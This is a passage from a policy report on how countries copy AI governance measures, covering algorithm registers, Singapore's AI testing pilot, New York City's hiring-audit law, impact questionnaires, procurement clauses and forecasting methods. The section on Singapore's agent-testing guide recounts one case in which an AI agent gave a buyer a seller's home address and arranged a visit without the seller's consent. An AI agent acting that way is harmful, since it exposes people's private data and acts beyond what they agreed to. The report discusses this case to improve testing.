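Events since 2021 have partly supported both arguments. The Dutch register now includes hundreds of systems that the government itself classes as impactful, and 41 that it classes as high-risk, so Cath and Jansen were too pessimistic about what officials would add. But the register was also supposed to help restore trust after the childcare benefits scandal, and on 5 December 2026 Dagblad010's *Dienst Toeslagen gebruikt nog bekritiseerd algoritme* (2026), citing the newspaper *de Volkskrant*, reported that the benefits agency was still using an unregistered algorithm with serious flaws. The algorithm identifies parents who may have to repay a lot of childcare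 benefit, so that the agency can offer them help. The Netherlands Court of Audit had warned in May 2025 that fraud investigators could see notes from the help sessions.

Some gaps in the registers are deliberate. A Dutch government letter to the lower house of parliament allows organisations to withhold all or part of an entry on an algorithm that selects people for checks, because fraudsters could use the details to avoid detection. The EU's database will keep systems for policing, migration and border control in a section that the public can't see. The concern is reasonable, but this secrecy means that the public learns least about the algorithms most likely to harm someone wrongly suspected of fraud, so those systems need an inspector who can see the full entry.

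The 2026 audit casts doubt on Floridi's claim that officials behave better when someone may be watching. It found the impact assessment field empty two thirds of the time, and officials who expected scrutiny would probably have filled it in more often.

The stronger version of Cath and Jansen's objection, that a register takes the place of real control, would require evidence that a government avoided a stricter measure because it had a register. The Dutch government did reject a legal duty, but it was a duty to register algorithms, not to limit them. Parliament, the regulator and the auditors have also used gaps in the register to demand more.

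### Whether registers change anything

The figures so far measure uptake and the quality of entries. There appears to be no study showing that a register led a government to change a decision, fixed an error that harmed someone, or increased public trust.

The closest evidence is about officials rather than the public. Peljto and colleagues summarise a 2024 study by Nieuwenhuizen, who found that Dutch regulators and campaign groups got little use out of the register, but that filling in an entry made civil servants ask whether a system was justified, what its legal basis was and how they were managing its risks. Nieuwenhuizen called registration a "meaningful box-ticking exercise". The Dutch competition authority also gained a clearer picture of its own algorithms, according to Digital Government's *How to gain more insight into your own algorithms?* (2026). These benefits are plausible,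 but the evidence for them is what officials report, and nobody has shown that the reflection led them to stop or repair a system.

If this internal effect is the main benefit, a host country needs officials with time to answer the questions properly and a manager who will send back bad answers. It can do without the conditions that supporters of registers usually have in mind, such as a vigorous press and residents who read the entries. A register may therefore suit countries where few people outside government could use it, though an internal list might do almost as well there.

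Outsiders who have forced corrections to government algorithms in the Netherlands have relied on powers other than the register. Before any register existed, campaigners won a court case against an automated system for detecting welfare fraud. The Court of Audit found the flaws in the benefits agency's algorithm even though the algorithm was not in the register. A register could speed up such work by helping auditors and lawyers decide where to look, but only if it lists the systems they care about.

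The effect would not be hard to study. Dutch municipalities joined at different times, so researchers could compare early and late joiners, as Cornelli and colleagues did with sandbox firms. The outcomes could be how often each group withdrew an algorithm or lost an appeal over an automated decision. To measure the effect on public trust, researchers could show a register entry to a random half of the people affected by a system and ask both halves the same questions.

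## AI testing, audit and impact-assessment schemes

To find out whether a registered AI system works properly, someone still has to test it, audit it or at least question the people who run it. Assurance schemes depend on someone requiring an assessment, a competent person carrying it out and reporting on it, and a buyer or regulator acting on the report, for instance by refusing to buy the system or by fining its owner.

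The table shows who takes these steps in five schemes.

| Scheme | Who requires the assessment | Who carries it out | Who sees the result | Who can act on it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore's assurance pilot | Nobody (companies volunteer) | Outside testing firms | The company and its tester | The company |
| New York City's hiring-tool law | The city | An auditor the employer hires | Anyone who finds it on the employer's website | Job applicants and a city agency |
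| Canada's impact assessment | The federal government, for its own departments | The department | The public | The department and the Treasury Board |
| Australia's federal pilot | Nobody (agencies volunteered) | The agency's staff | The agency | The agency |
| EU model contract clauses | The public body buying the system | Mostly the supplier | The buyer | The buyer |

The questionnaire or test method is the easiest part to copy, because it is usually a public document or free software. Trained assessors are much scarcer. Britain has a large professional services industry, yet its science and technology department (DSIT) needed a plan to develop the market for AI assurance, the *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025). *Trusted third party AI assurance DSIT roadmap*, a summary by the law firm Burges Salmon, lists a shortage of talent and unclear standards for judging the quality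 of an audit among the obstacles. A country with fewer accountants and software testers will probably find it harder to develop such a market. It also needs buyers who ask for reports and a regulator that notices when one is missing.

### Singapore's tests with volunteer companies

In 2022 Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), which regulates telecoms and media and promotes the digital economy, launched AI Verify, a testing framework with free software. A company runs the tests on its own system, for example to check whether a model is less accurate for one group of people, and answers questions about how it manages the system. AI Verify has no pass mark. It worked better for models that sort or predict things than for chatbots, so IMDA and its non-profit subsidiary, the AI Verify Foundation, later developed separate methods for generative AI.

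Their 2025 pilot, which paired 17 organisations with 16 testing firms, was partly meant to find out what those methods should be. According to the AI Verify Foundation's *Global AI Assurance Pilot* (2025), 16 of the 17 applications were already in use, though seven of them only in trial versions or with selected users. Twelve served an organisation's own staff, and 12 had a person involved in the workflow. The testers examined the whole application rather than the language model inside it. Each organisation chose the risks that mattered most to it, most often inaccurate answers, breaches of industry-specific rules, and offensive or unsafe content.

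Changi General Hospital, for example, uses AI to summarise medical reports and recommend follow-up for patients. The testing firm, Softserve, compared the AI's final recommendations with a doctor's. It also compared the facts the AI extracted from each report with an expert's list, and worked out what medical guidelines recommend for those facts. If a recommendation is wrong, the hospital can now tell whether the AI misread the report or went wrong later.

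Another tester checked a tool for screening job candidates by calculating how often it favoured each sex and race, the measure that New York City's law requires. This illustrates how easily a test method can be used in another country.

The main difficulty was finding suitable test data, which 13 of the 17 participants named as a major challenge. Ready-made sets of questions rarely fitted the application, so testers and staff had to write their own. Fourteen testers had a language model grade the answers, usually with people checking a sample of the grades. The names of measures could also be misleading. A "faithfulness" score may measure how much of an answer the source document supports, or only how much of it the source does not contradict. An invented detail the source never mentions would lower the first kind of score but not the second.

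Many tests took 50 to 100 hours of work over two to four weeks, and most used a few hundred test cases. That is enough to find common faults but not rare ones. If an application fails in a share *p* of cases, the chance that *n* tests reveal at least one failure is

1 − (1 − p)^n

A set of 300 tests has a 95% chance of revealing a fault that occurs in 1% of cases, but only a 26% chance of revealing one that occurs in 0.1% of cases. A chatbot that answers 10,000 questions a day would still make that rarer mistake about ten times a day.

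People can easily read too much into a clean test result. A guest article in the pilot's report, by the co-founder of a testing firm, claims that about 10,000 tests are enough to catch a fault that occurs in 0.01% of cases with 99.99% confidence. If the tests are independent, 10,000 would catch it only about 63% of the time, and 99.99% confidence would take about 92,000. A host country therefore needs buyers and officials who can judge test reports, as well as people who can write them.

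IMDA and the foundation chose not to ask for the test results, so the pilot's lessons are about how to test. Nobody outside the participating companies can say how many applications failed or how many the companies fixed.

### What followed in 2026

By May 2026 the Global AI Assurance Sandbox, the pilot's successor, had supported tests of 30 applications in 14 sectors, according to the AI Verify Foundation's *Recap of AI Assurance Exchange ISE and ATxSummit 2026* (2026). The newest group had 13 pairs of companies and testers, so the total seems to include the pilot's 17.

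Participants in the pilot had also asked for a way to tell good testers from bad ones. In October 2026 the foundation accredited its first five testing firms, AIDX Tech, Knovel Engineering, PwC Singapore, Resaro and Vulcan (AsiaOne, *No single safeguard is sufficient*, 2026). All five, or their parent brands, had been testers in the pilot. A country that copied the accreditation rules without first running something like the pilot might have few experienced firms to accredit.

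Accreditation also gives buyers only limited assurance. It lasts 12 months and covers only the kinds of testing that a firm has shown it can do. The AI Verify Foundation's *AI Tester Accreditation Programme* warns that accreditation does not guarantee that any system is safe, and that a test does not cover later changes to the system. Firms must commit to doing business in Singapore, so the programme is partly a way to build a local industry.

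The pilot's findings are becoming outdated, too. Only three of its 17 applications used an AI agent, a system that plans and carries out tasks by itself, to run a workflow. IMDA has since published a separate guide for testing agents. At the guide's launch, IMDA's chief executive described an agent that gave a buyer a seller's home address and arranged a visit without the seller's knowledge. The guide advises testers to examine every action an agent takes, because the final result can look fine even when an earlier step was harmful.

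Singapore is now trying to make its testing methods easier for other countries to adopt. Enterprise Singapore's *Singapore champions new global AI testing standardisation efforts* describes a proposed international standard, ISO/IEC 42119-8, for testing generative AI with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions, and red teaming, in which testers try to make a system misbehave.

### Volunteers and companies under compulsion

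Companies risk little by joining Singapore's scheme. Under the terms in the AI Verify Foundation's *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2025), the results stay between the company and its tester, and a participant can choose not to involve regulators. A company can therefore encourage its tester to look hard for faults. If a law made the company publish the results, it would be better off with a tester that found none, and companies normally choose and pay their own auditors.

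Evidence from pollution control suggests that this is a serious problem. *Null Compliance* (2024), a study of New York's hiring law, cites several papers that found firms and outside auditors had reported false data on air quality. One of these papers, by the economist Esther Duflo and colleagues, describes an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories chose and paid the auditors who measured their emissions. The researchers instead assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. The auditors then reported more truthfully, and the factories polluted less.

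Some of the Singapore findings should still hold where testing is compulsory. Companies required to take part are unlikely to have better test data than the volunteers did, and testing them will probably take at least as many hours because their staff will be less helpful. But the pilot gives no reason to expect honest reports from testers whose clients want favourable ones. A host country that plans to make testing compulsory would need to decide who assigns, pays and checks the testers, decisions that the pilot did not require.

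### The same test in different laboratories and languages

The AI Verify Foundation's *What's next?* reports that the pilot's participants wanted test standards good enough that two testers examining the same system would reach the same result. Government institutes that test advanced AI models have tried to find out how far current testing is from that goal.

In November 2024 the American, British and Singaporean AI Safety Institutes (AISIs) led an exercise that ran the same benchmarks, including school maths problems and reading comprehension, on the same model, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. Singapore AISI's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) describes the exercise as a proof of concept. A summary by Korea AISI gives the need to align methods as a main lesson.

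Even with a fixed list of questions, each laboratory decides how to phrase the instructions, how many worked examples to show the model, how much randomness to allow in its answers, and whether "twelve dollars" counts as correct when the answer key has "12". Any of these choices can change the score of an unchanged model. Laboratories may also use different testing software, such as Singapore's Moonshot or Britain's Inspect.

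Singapore AISI's *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) describes a second exercise, led by Singapore, Japan and Britain, that tested two models in ten languages to see whether results change with the language of the test. The Korean summary lists imperfect translation, subjective scoring and the limits of automated grading as the difficulties.

Invented numbers show how grading alone can distort a comparison. Suppose a model gives unsafe answers to 8% of dangerous requests in both English and Malay. The automated grader recognises 90% of the unsafe answers in English but only 50% in Malay. The reported rates are

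English: 0.08 × 0.9 = 7.2%

Malay: 0.08 × 0.5 = 4.0%

The model appears safer in Malay than in English, although it behaves the same in both. A Malaysian official who relied on these figures would mistakenly worry less than an English-speaking one. Malay speakers can correct the error by grading a sample of answers themselves.

Countries also differ in what counts as a bad answer. In Singapore's pilot, the supplier of a chatbot for Malaysian public services worried most about offending religious, cultural and racial sensitivities in Malaysia, and its tester wrote prompts to test for this. A good score on those prompts would be little help to a Norwegian city buying the same chatbot.

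Agents are harder still to test consistently, because they take many steps and one different choice early can change everything after it. *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025), from Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, describes a third exercise, which covered leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity. All three exercises were mainly meant to improve methods, and the institutes had good reason to cooperate. Commercial testers, who guard their methods from competitors, will probably agree with each other less often.

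A host country should treat a foreign test score as evidence about one model in one language, as one laboratory chose to test it. Rerunning the test at home is often inexpensive.

### New York City's law on hiring tools

New York City's compulsory audit is the most prominent, and it is a warning to governments that want to copy it. The city passed Local Law 144 in 2021, and its Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) began enforcing it on 5 July 2023. Employers that use certain automated tools in hiring or promotion must have an independent auditor check the tools for bias by sex and race each year, post a summary of the audit on their websites, and tell applicants that they use the tools. Applicants could then avoid employers with biased tools, which would give employers a reason to choose fairer tools.

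The auditor's main task is to calculate an impact ratio, a group's selection rate divided by the rate of the most selected group. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, give a simple example. If 100 men and 100 women apply, and the tool advances 50 of the men and 40 of the women, the impact ratio for women is

(40 ÷ 100) ÷ (50 ÷ 100) = 0.8

American federal agencies have generally regarded a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of discrimination, a rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer with a ratio of 0.5 complies if it publishes the number.

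For *Null Compliance*, 155 Cornell University students searched the websites of 391 employers in the autumn of 2023, spending up to half an hour on each. Including later checks, the researchers found audit reports from 18 employers and notices to applicants from 13. Of the 267 employers with open jobs in New York City, only 14 had posted an audit.

The law may not have applied to some of the roughly 95% of employers that seemed to be breaking it. It covers a tool only if the employer relies on its score alone, gives the score more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other conclusions, including a person's. The law could therefore apply to one employer and not to another that uses the same software. Each employer decides for itself whether its tool qualifies, and outsiders can't check. When the researchers questioned employers, 23 of the 26 that answered said the law did not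 apply to them.

A missing audit could therefore mean that the employer has no such tool, considers its tool exempt, did an audit and kept it private, or posted the report where the researchers didn't find it. They call this ambiguity "null compliance". If the law covered only 20 of the 391 employers, the 18 audits would mean that 90% complied. If it covered 300, only 6% did. No one knows how many of the 391 it covered, so another city can't use New York's experience to predict what share of employers would obey the same law.

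The audits that employers did post look suspiciously good. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in them were below 0.8, the threshold in the four-fifths rule. Yet in interviews for a companion study, people in the auditing industry said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, violate that rule. Several also had clients that paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. Employers have a reason to do this, because a published ratio of 0.6 could help someone sue them for discrimination. A discrimination case can cost much more than the fine for not publishing, which is at most $1,500 a day, or $547,500 over a year.

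Gerchick and colleagues spent hundreds of hours collecting every audit they could find up to November 2024, and found 116. These covered only about 2% of the 500 largest American companies. Many of the audits lacked data on applicants' sex or race, and the researchers show that tools that appeared to pass the four-fifths rule could often fail it once the applicants with missing data were counted.

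Suppose a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women, a ratio of 0.9. It also advances 30 of another 100 applicants who did not state their sex. If they were all women, the rate for women would be 75 out of 200, or 37.5%, and the ratio would fall to 0.75.

Some employers and auditors also posted each new audit at the same web address as the last, which erased the old results. Gerchick and colleagues recommend that future laws require a central public collection of audits, a standard format and the preservation of old versions. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the law also lets the auditor decide much of the method, including how to get access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

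### The state's review of the city's enforcement

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, judged New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The city relied on complaints to enforce the law, but when the state's auditors phoned its hotline with test complaints about hiring tools, 75% of the calls never reached the right department. City officials had also reviewed the posted audits of 32 companies and found one problem, while the state's auditors found at least 17 potential problems at the same companies.

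Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the department had found those 32 companies in publications by Cornell researchers and the American Civil Liberties Union. Academics and campaigners had in effect done the city's search. The list included only companies that had posted something, so the review couldn't catch a company that ignored the law completely.

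The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance, but this is weak reassurance because outsiders can hardly produce such evidence under this law. It accepted 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. However, it declined to look for violations beyond those people complain about or to study why it receives so few complaints, citing a lack of resources.

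DLA Piper, a law firm, tells employers that they may face much stricter enforcement. Timko and Schmidt, whose consultancy sells these audits, also expect enforcement to improve. There is reason to doubt this, because the department refuses to search for violations and both firms benefit if employers are worried. Better handling of complaints will achieve little while applicants don't know which tools the law covers.

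### What other states did differently

Illinois, California and Colorado have since made their own rules on AI in hiring, but none copied New York's requirement that employers post an audit. Illinois amended its human rights law in 2024 to ban employers from using AI in ways that discriminate and to require them to tell workers and applicants when they use it. The Illinois law covers discriminatory outcomes, while New York's only requires disclosure. California's 2025 rules let a court consider whether an employer tested its tool for bias, which gives employers a reason to test even though no rule requires it.

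Colorado's 2024 act, as first passed, was closest to an audit law. It required companies to assess their systems each year, placed duties on developers as well as users, and let the attorney general demand the assessments. It also covered any system that was a "substantial factor" in an important decision, which left employers less room to exempt themselves. But legislators postponed its start from February to June 2026, so it has no track record to compare with New York's.

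These differences address weaknesses in Local Law 144, though it is too early to tell whether they work better. A city that wants to copy New York's law could keep the impact ratio, which is simple to calculate, and change almost everything else. The most useful change would be to make every employer above a certain size file a short statement, even if it uses no tool that the law covers. The regulator could then count the employers that report using one, which it needs to calculate a compliance rate, and check a sample of the statements.

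### Canada's questionnaire and its consequences

Governments also assess their own systems, usually with a questionnaire. Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment is the best-known example. Under a 2019 federal directive, a department must complete it before using an automated system to make, or help make, administrative decisions about people. Officials answer questions about the system's purpose, data and possible effects, and the resulting score places the system in one of four impact levels.

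The level determines what the department must do. For systems in the top two levels, for example, a person has to make the final decision. A department that earns at least 80% of the available points for reducing risk has 15% deducted from the system's score. Level III starts just above 50%, so a system that scores 55% before the deduction drops to level II, where it may decide cases without a person's direct involvement.

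Any government could translate the public questionnaire in a few weeks, but without an equivalent of the directive, the same 55% score would have no consequences. Even with one, the department that wants the system answers the questions, so it has a reason to score just below a threshold. A host country would need someone outside the department who understands the system to check a sample of answers.

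No published study seems to have tested whether different officials would give the same system the same score, or whether the assessment has led departments to change or drop systems. The tool's reputation therefore depends mostly on its design.

### Australia tries a state's tool in federal agencies

Australia's federal government built on the work of the state of New South Wales, which had required its agencies to assess their AI projects with a standard framework since 2022. The federal Digital Transformation Agency drafted its own version and tested it with staff from 21 agencies from September to November 2024 before settling on a final text, according to its *Findings and recommendations*.

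A pilot like this is an inexpensive way for a host to find problems in a borrowed tool, even when the tool comes from a state in the same country. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Context, data and rationale* reports that more than half of survey responses rated the assessment useful for ensuring responsible use of AI. The same proportion said it had helped them manage risks that their existing procedures would have missed, and about 70% found the questions clear. But participants had trouble with the section on rating risks, the most important part, and the legal review section also needed work.

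The agency published the results in November 2025, a year after the pilot ended, and planned to use them to revise the tool. It also renamed the "AI assurance framework" the "AI impact assessment tool". The new name is more accurate because agencies use the tool to assess their own projects, without outside testing.

All 21 agencies had volunteered, so their staff were probably more interested in AI than most. If they struggled to rate risks, staff in less willing agencies will probably struggle more. Their favourable opinions are less likely to carry over, because an official with no interest in AI may see the same form as a chore. The published findings cover how users experienced the form, so the agency could learn more by asking two teams to assess the same project separately and comparing their ratings.

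### Amsterdam's contract terms become EU model clauses

A public body that buys AI can also impose requirements through the contract, without a new law. In 2018 Amsterdam wrote standard terms for buying algorithmic systems. A network of public buyers supported by the European Commission used those terms as the basis for clauses that any public body in the EU could adopt (Procurement of AI Community, *Draft EU Clauses*, 2023, introduction).

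The network kept Amsterdam's idea but changed much of the content. It drew most of the new requirements from the draft AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, and wrote one version for high-risk systems and another for the rest. This is what Dolowitz and Marsh call a combination, since the form came from a city and the substance from EU legislation. Amsterdam's experience with its own terms is therefore only partial evidence about the European ones.

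The Procurement of AI Community's *EU model contractual AI clauses* is voluntary and is not an official EU document. It leaves each buyer to judge case by case whether the clauses are sufficient and proportionate, and to adapt them to the purchase. A small town and a national tax office can therefore start from the same text, but each needs someone who knows which clauses matter for the system it is buying.

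The network updated the clauses in March 2025 to match the final AI Act and added a commentary on how to use them. In *No meaningful progress on EU model clauses for AI procurement*, Sanchez-Graells considers the update very minor and criticises the commentary for explaining little about how to put the clauses into practice. This matters most for buyers without their own specialist lawyers, who need the clauses most.

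No one appears to have published an evaluation of either set of terms. A useful evaluation would show how often suppliers accepted the clauses, whether buyers used the rights they gained, and whether any supplier fixed a system as a result. A large city can refuse to sign a contract without the clauses, while a small town buying a standard product from a multinational company may have to accept the company's own contract.

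## Forecasting the result before copying a measure

A small town may expect a multinational supplier to refuse to sign the EU's model clauses because the town lacks bargaining power. This is a useful forecast, made by checking what one step in the plan depends on. *External validity and policy adaptation* (Williams, 2017) turns this kind of reasoning into a procedure for officials called mechanism mapping.

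*External Validity and Policy Adaptation* (Williams, 2018) begins with a case where nobody made such a forecast. In 2015 Zimbabwe's government adopted a new HIV treatment nationwide. It had outperformed the older drugs in randomised trials, and the World Health Organization recommended it for all of sub-Saharan Africa. Many patients soon stopped taking it. One of its drugs, efavirenz, can cause hallucinations and suicidal thoughts in people with a genetic variant that is rare worldwide but common in Zimbabwe. Zimbabwean scientists had identified the problem years earlier, so talking to them would have helped the officials more than another foreign trial.

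### Mapping the mechanism

The official first writes out the steps by which the measure is supposed to work, from money and staff to the final result. Under each step, the official notes the condition it needs, followed by the actual situation in the host country. Where the two don't match, the official changes the design and checks the new version the same way.

Suppose a data protection authority wants to copy Norway's AI sandbox so that hospitals handle patient data better. Its map might look like this:

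1. The government pays for a team. There must be lawyers and technologists willing to work for a public salary.
2. Hospitals bring their AI projects. They must be unsure whether a project is lawful, worried about getting it wrong, and willing to discuss it with a regulator.
3. The team gives clear answers. It needs the authority to interpret the law, and no other regulator should contradict it.
4. Hospitals change or drop unlawful projects. They must control the system, which they may not if they rent it from a supplier.
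5. Other hospitals follow the published answers. Somebody in each hospital has to read them.

If the authority has never fined a hospital, steps 2 and 4 will probably fail, because hospitals have little reason to ask for advice or act on it. The health ministry could instead refuse to fund any hospital AI project that has not been through the sandbox. This design doesn't rely on fines, but it works only if the ministry pays for most hospital AI and its staff are willing to turn down a popular project. If hospitals buy AI from their own budgets, which officials can find out with a few phone calls, this design will fail too.

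Nobody can check every feature of a country, so a forecaster has to choose the ones that matter. Williams suggests looking at how results differed within the original studies. A review of food supplement programmes, for example, found that other family members ate 64% of the food when workers delivered it to the home and 15% when recipients ate it at a feeding centre. A host should therefore check who controls food at home. Similarly, Cornelli and colleagues found that the British sandbox mainly helped firms under four years old, so a host should count its young firms. Williams also recommends asking the people affected, who often know what will go wrong. River Financial, for example, could have told state legislators why it had no use for most state sandboxes.

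The method looks more powerful in hindsight than it would have in advance. Williams maps Bangladesh's nutrition project and finds one mismatch, mothers' lack of control over the family's food. But Williams drew the map long after the project failed, and other researchers blame other steps. The World Bank's review listed eleven quite different ways to change the project. An official drawing the map in 1995 would probably have found several doubtful steps without knowing which was the worst.

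Williams acknowledges two other limits. A map can show whether a measure is likely to do better or worse than it did abroad, but not by how much. If one local difference helps and another hurts, it may not show which is more likely.

Changing a measure's design also weakens the foreign evidence for it, and studies that compare adapted programmes with exact copies disagree about which do better. A study of 307 social programmes in Germany and Sweden found that new and adapted programmes did better than exact copies. Another found that several parenting programmes from the United States and Australia worked at least as well in non-Western countries with little adaptation. These averages don't show whether there was a good reason for each change. It is sensible to change a measure only where a check has found a missing condition, since any other change weakens the evidence without fixing a known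 problem.

### Six conditions to check first

The same few conditions account for much of what went right and wrong in the cases, from Arizona's sandbox to New York's audits.

| Condition | Case behind it | Question for the host |
|---|---|---|
| A rule that really binds, which the measure can relax or clarify | River Financial joined Hawaii's sandbox because the state's licence kept it out, and ignored sandboxes in states where it could already trade | Who has dropped or delayed a project because of this rule? |
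| Legal power over the rule | Arizona could not waive federal law, and German supervisors had no mandate to promote competition | Which body can waive or interpret the rule, and where does the law say so? |
| Staff and budget | Norway's sandbox cost about 2.1 million kroner per project, and officials sometimes postponed enforcement cases to run it | Who will do the work, and what will they stop doing? |
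| Enough eligible participants | Some countries closed fintech sandboxes because no firm was ready to test | Can officials name 20 organisations that would qualify? |
| Someone who uses the output | Norway's sandbox recommended a legal change for the welfare agency, and nobody seems to have acted on it | Who will receive the result, and which decision could it change? |
| A penalty for ignoring the measure | New York City relied on complaints to enforce its audit law, and most test calls about hiring tools never reached the right office | When did the regulator last penalise anyone? |

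A measure usually needs several of these at once. Suppose a host needs all six and thinks each is 80% likely to be present. If they were independent, the chance of having them all would be

0.8⁶ ≈ 26%

In practice the conditions tend to occur together, because a country with a strong regulator is also more likely to have staff, legal powers and credible penalties. If they always occurred together, the chance would be 80%. The actual chance is between the two figures, so an official who thinks "probably yes" about every row should be less confident about all of them together.

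Some conditions are much easier to put in place than others. A parliament can change a regulator's mandate or budget within a year or two. Convincing companies that the regulator will punish them takes longer, because the regulator has to punish someone first.

### A worked forecast, with invented numbers

A host country that has checked these conditions may still want to know how much a measure would achieve. Suppose it is considering a British-style fintech sandbox and expects 40 applications. The figure of 40 is invented, as is the 8% effect from the earlier example of a country with fewer young firms than the source country.

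At the early British sandbox's acceptance rate of 31%, 40 applications give about 12 firms.

The British estimate of a 15% gain is worth about $700,000 per firm. For a gain of 8%, if deals are as large as in Britain, that becomes

$700,000 × 8 ÷ 15 ≈ $373,000 per firm

and 12 firms would raise about $4.5 million more in total.

This assumes that investors care about the regulator's approval. If the officials think there is a 40% chance that they do, and that the sandbox has no effect otherwise, the expected gain is

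0.4 × $4.5 million = $1.8 million

On these assumptions, the country will get either $4.5 million or nothing, and the $1.8 million forecast is the average of the two, weighted by their probabilities.

The forecast is the product of its inputs, so halving any one of them halves the forecast. Some inputs could be further off than others. The table changes one input at a time and holds the rest fixed.

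| Input | Value used | Plausible range | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applications | 40 | 15 (Arizona by 2019) to 44 (Spain's AI pilot) | $0.7–2.1 million |
| Share accepted | 31% | 10% (Britain now) to 35% | $0.6–2.1 million |
| Size of deals compared with Britain's | Same | A quarter to the same | $0.4–1.8 million |
| Effect on capital raised | 8% | 0% to 15% | $0–3.4 million |
| Chance that investors trust the regulator's approval | 40% | 10% to 90% | $0.4–4.0 million |

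The forecast depends most on investors' trust and almost as much on the size of the effect. The range for the effect starts at zero because Hellmann and colleagues found no gain after firms entered the British sandbox. The range for trust is wide only because nobody has asked the investors yet. The host country can't settle the dispute between the two British studies, but it can interview 30 local investors in a few weeks.

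By a rough calculation, those interviews are worth at most about $800,000 to the host. Suppose the sandbox costs $200,000 per firm, about what a project cost in Norway, or $2.4 million for 12 firms. The expected gain is only $1.8 million, so without interviews the host would decide against it. If interviews could reveal for certain whether investors trust the regulator, there would be a 40% chance of learning that they do. The host would then open the sandbox and come out $2.1 million ahead, and a 40% chance of that is worth about $800,000 on average. Real interviews are worth less, because investors may say they would trust an approval and then ignore it.

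The calculation also overstates the sandbox's benefit because it counts a dollar of investment as a dollar of benefit, although investors expect their money back. A ministry that cares about consumers would need a different forecast, and the British studies provide no starting figure for it.

The host country should write down its forecast before the scheme opens. If officials expected 40 applications and got six, they and the next country to consider the scheme will know which part of the reasoning was wrong.

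### Countries that affect each other's results

The forecast assumes that nothing that happens in other countries can change the host's result. That assumption is fair for a nutrition project but poor for AI, because AI companies sell across borders and can choose where to test.

If two neighbouring countries had 50 AI start-ups each and the first opened a sandbox, ten start-ups might move there from the second, leaving 60 in one country and 40 in the other. A researcher who compared the two would credit the sandbox with 20 extra start-ups, although the first country gained only ten and the region gained none. If the second country then copied the sandbox and the ten moved back, both would have 50 again, so the second country would not get the lead that the first had.

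Some governments hope to attract AI companies by opening a sandbox early. Ahern (2025), in *Operationalising AI regulatory sandboxes under the EU AI Act*, calls the risk that companies will shop around among countries "sandbox arbitrage". Sandboxes under the AI Act can't relax legal rules, so countries would have to compete through speed, better advice or a more lenient reading of the same law. Good advice can be worth copying, but leniency may attract companies only while other countries are stricter.

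A measure's benefits can also spread to other countries, which makes the measure look weaker than it is. If a company fixes a chatbot after testing it in Singapore, it will probably sell the corrected version in Malaysia too, even though the Malaysian government has done nothing. Someone who compared chatbots in the two countries would see no difference and might conclude that the testing was useless. If Malaysia later opened its own testing scheme, the scheme would find fewer faults because some had already been fixed.

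A host can allow for some of this by asking where the source country's participants came from. A forecast for a late adopter should exclude firms that moved from abroad, because the late adopter will compete with many other countries for them. Researchers can also choose outcomes that countries don't compete for. What neighbouring countries offer affects the number of AI companies in a country much more than it affects the share of tested systems whose faults developers fix after testing.

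### Results that go out of date

Time creates a similar problem. The political scientist Kevin Munger uses the term "temporal validity" for the question of whether a finding still holds later. Officials always apply a result after the study has ended, and in a field that changes quickly, a difference of a few years can matter as much as a difference in country.

New York City's audit law, for example, relies on the impact ratio, which works when a tool sorts a set of applications. An AI agent that searches the internet for candidates and writes to some of them has no set of applicants, so an auditor has no obvious denominator for selection rates. A city that had learned to audit the older tools would still have to work out what to measure.

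Error rates don't carry over either. Suppose testers find that a tool that predicts missed hospital appointments is wrong for 1% of patients. An agent that rebooks appointments might take 20 steps for each patient. With a 1% chance of an error at every step, and no way to notice its mistakes, the chance that it does the whole task correctly is

0.99²⁰ ≈ 82%

A regulator that considered 1% acceptable for the prediction tool would have to decide what to do about an agent that fails almost one patient in five.

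Other findings should last longer. In the Gujarat experiment, auditors reported more truthfully when the factories no longer chose and paid them. That result depends on how people respond to money, and there is no obvious reason for it to change with the next generation of AI. Most of the six conditions in the table should also last, since a regulator without legal powers or staff will struggle whatever the technology. A set of test questions, by contrast, might be obsolete within a year. When officials draw a mechanism map, they can mark the steps that depend on the technology and recheck those just before launch.

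Source countries can help by recording the date and type of system for every result and repeating a small part of the study each year. Suppose a testing scheme raised the share of systems that met a standard by 20 percentage points in its first year, 15 in the second and 10 in the third. A country about to copy it would do better to expect 5 points, continuing the trend, than the three-year average of 15 or the 20 that a single first-year study would have found.

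### Trials whose results travel

Forecasts would be easier if governments designed their pilots so that other countries could use the results. Most pilots are too small for this. Spain's AI sandbox admitted 12 systems. A standard formula gives the number of systems a trial needs in each of two groups, one inside the sandbox and one outside:

n ≈ 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ is the share of systems that would meet the legal requirements without the sandbox, and p₂ is the share with it. The constant 7.84 gives the trial an 80% chance of detecting the difference, with a 5% risk of a false alarm if there is none. If the sandbox raised the share from 50% to 70%, which would be a large effect, each group would need

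7.84 × (0.25 + 0.21) ÷ 0.04 ≈ 90 systems

Spain alone would need seven or eight rounds. Eight countries with 12 systems in each group could do it in one round, but only if all eight measured the same thing in the same way. CIPL (2025), a data policy think tank, recommends measurable success criteria for the EU's AI sandboxes and matching evaluation criteria across member states. Verfassungsblog's *The 28th Regime* (2025) proposes a similar approach for company law, where willing countries would try out simplified rules and judge them by common indicators.

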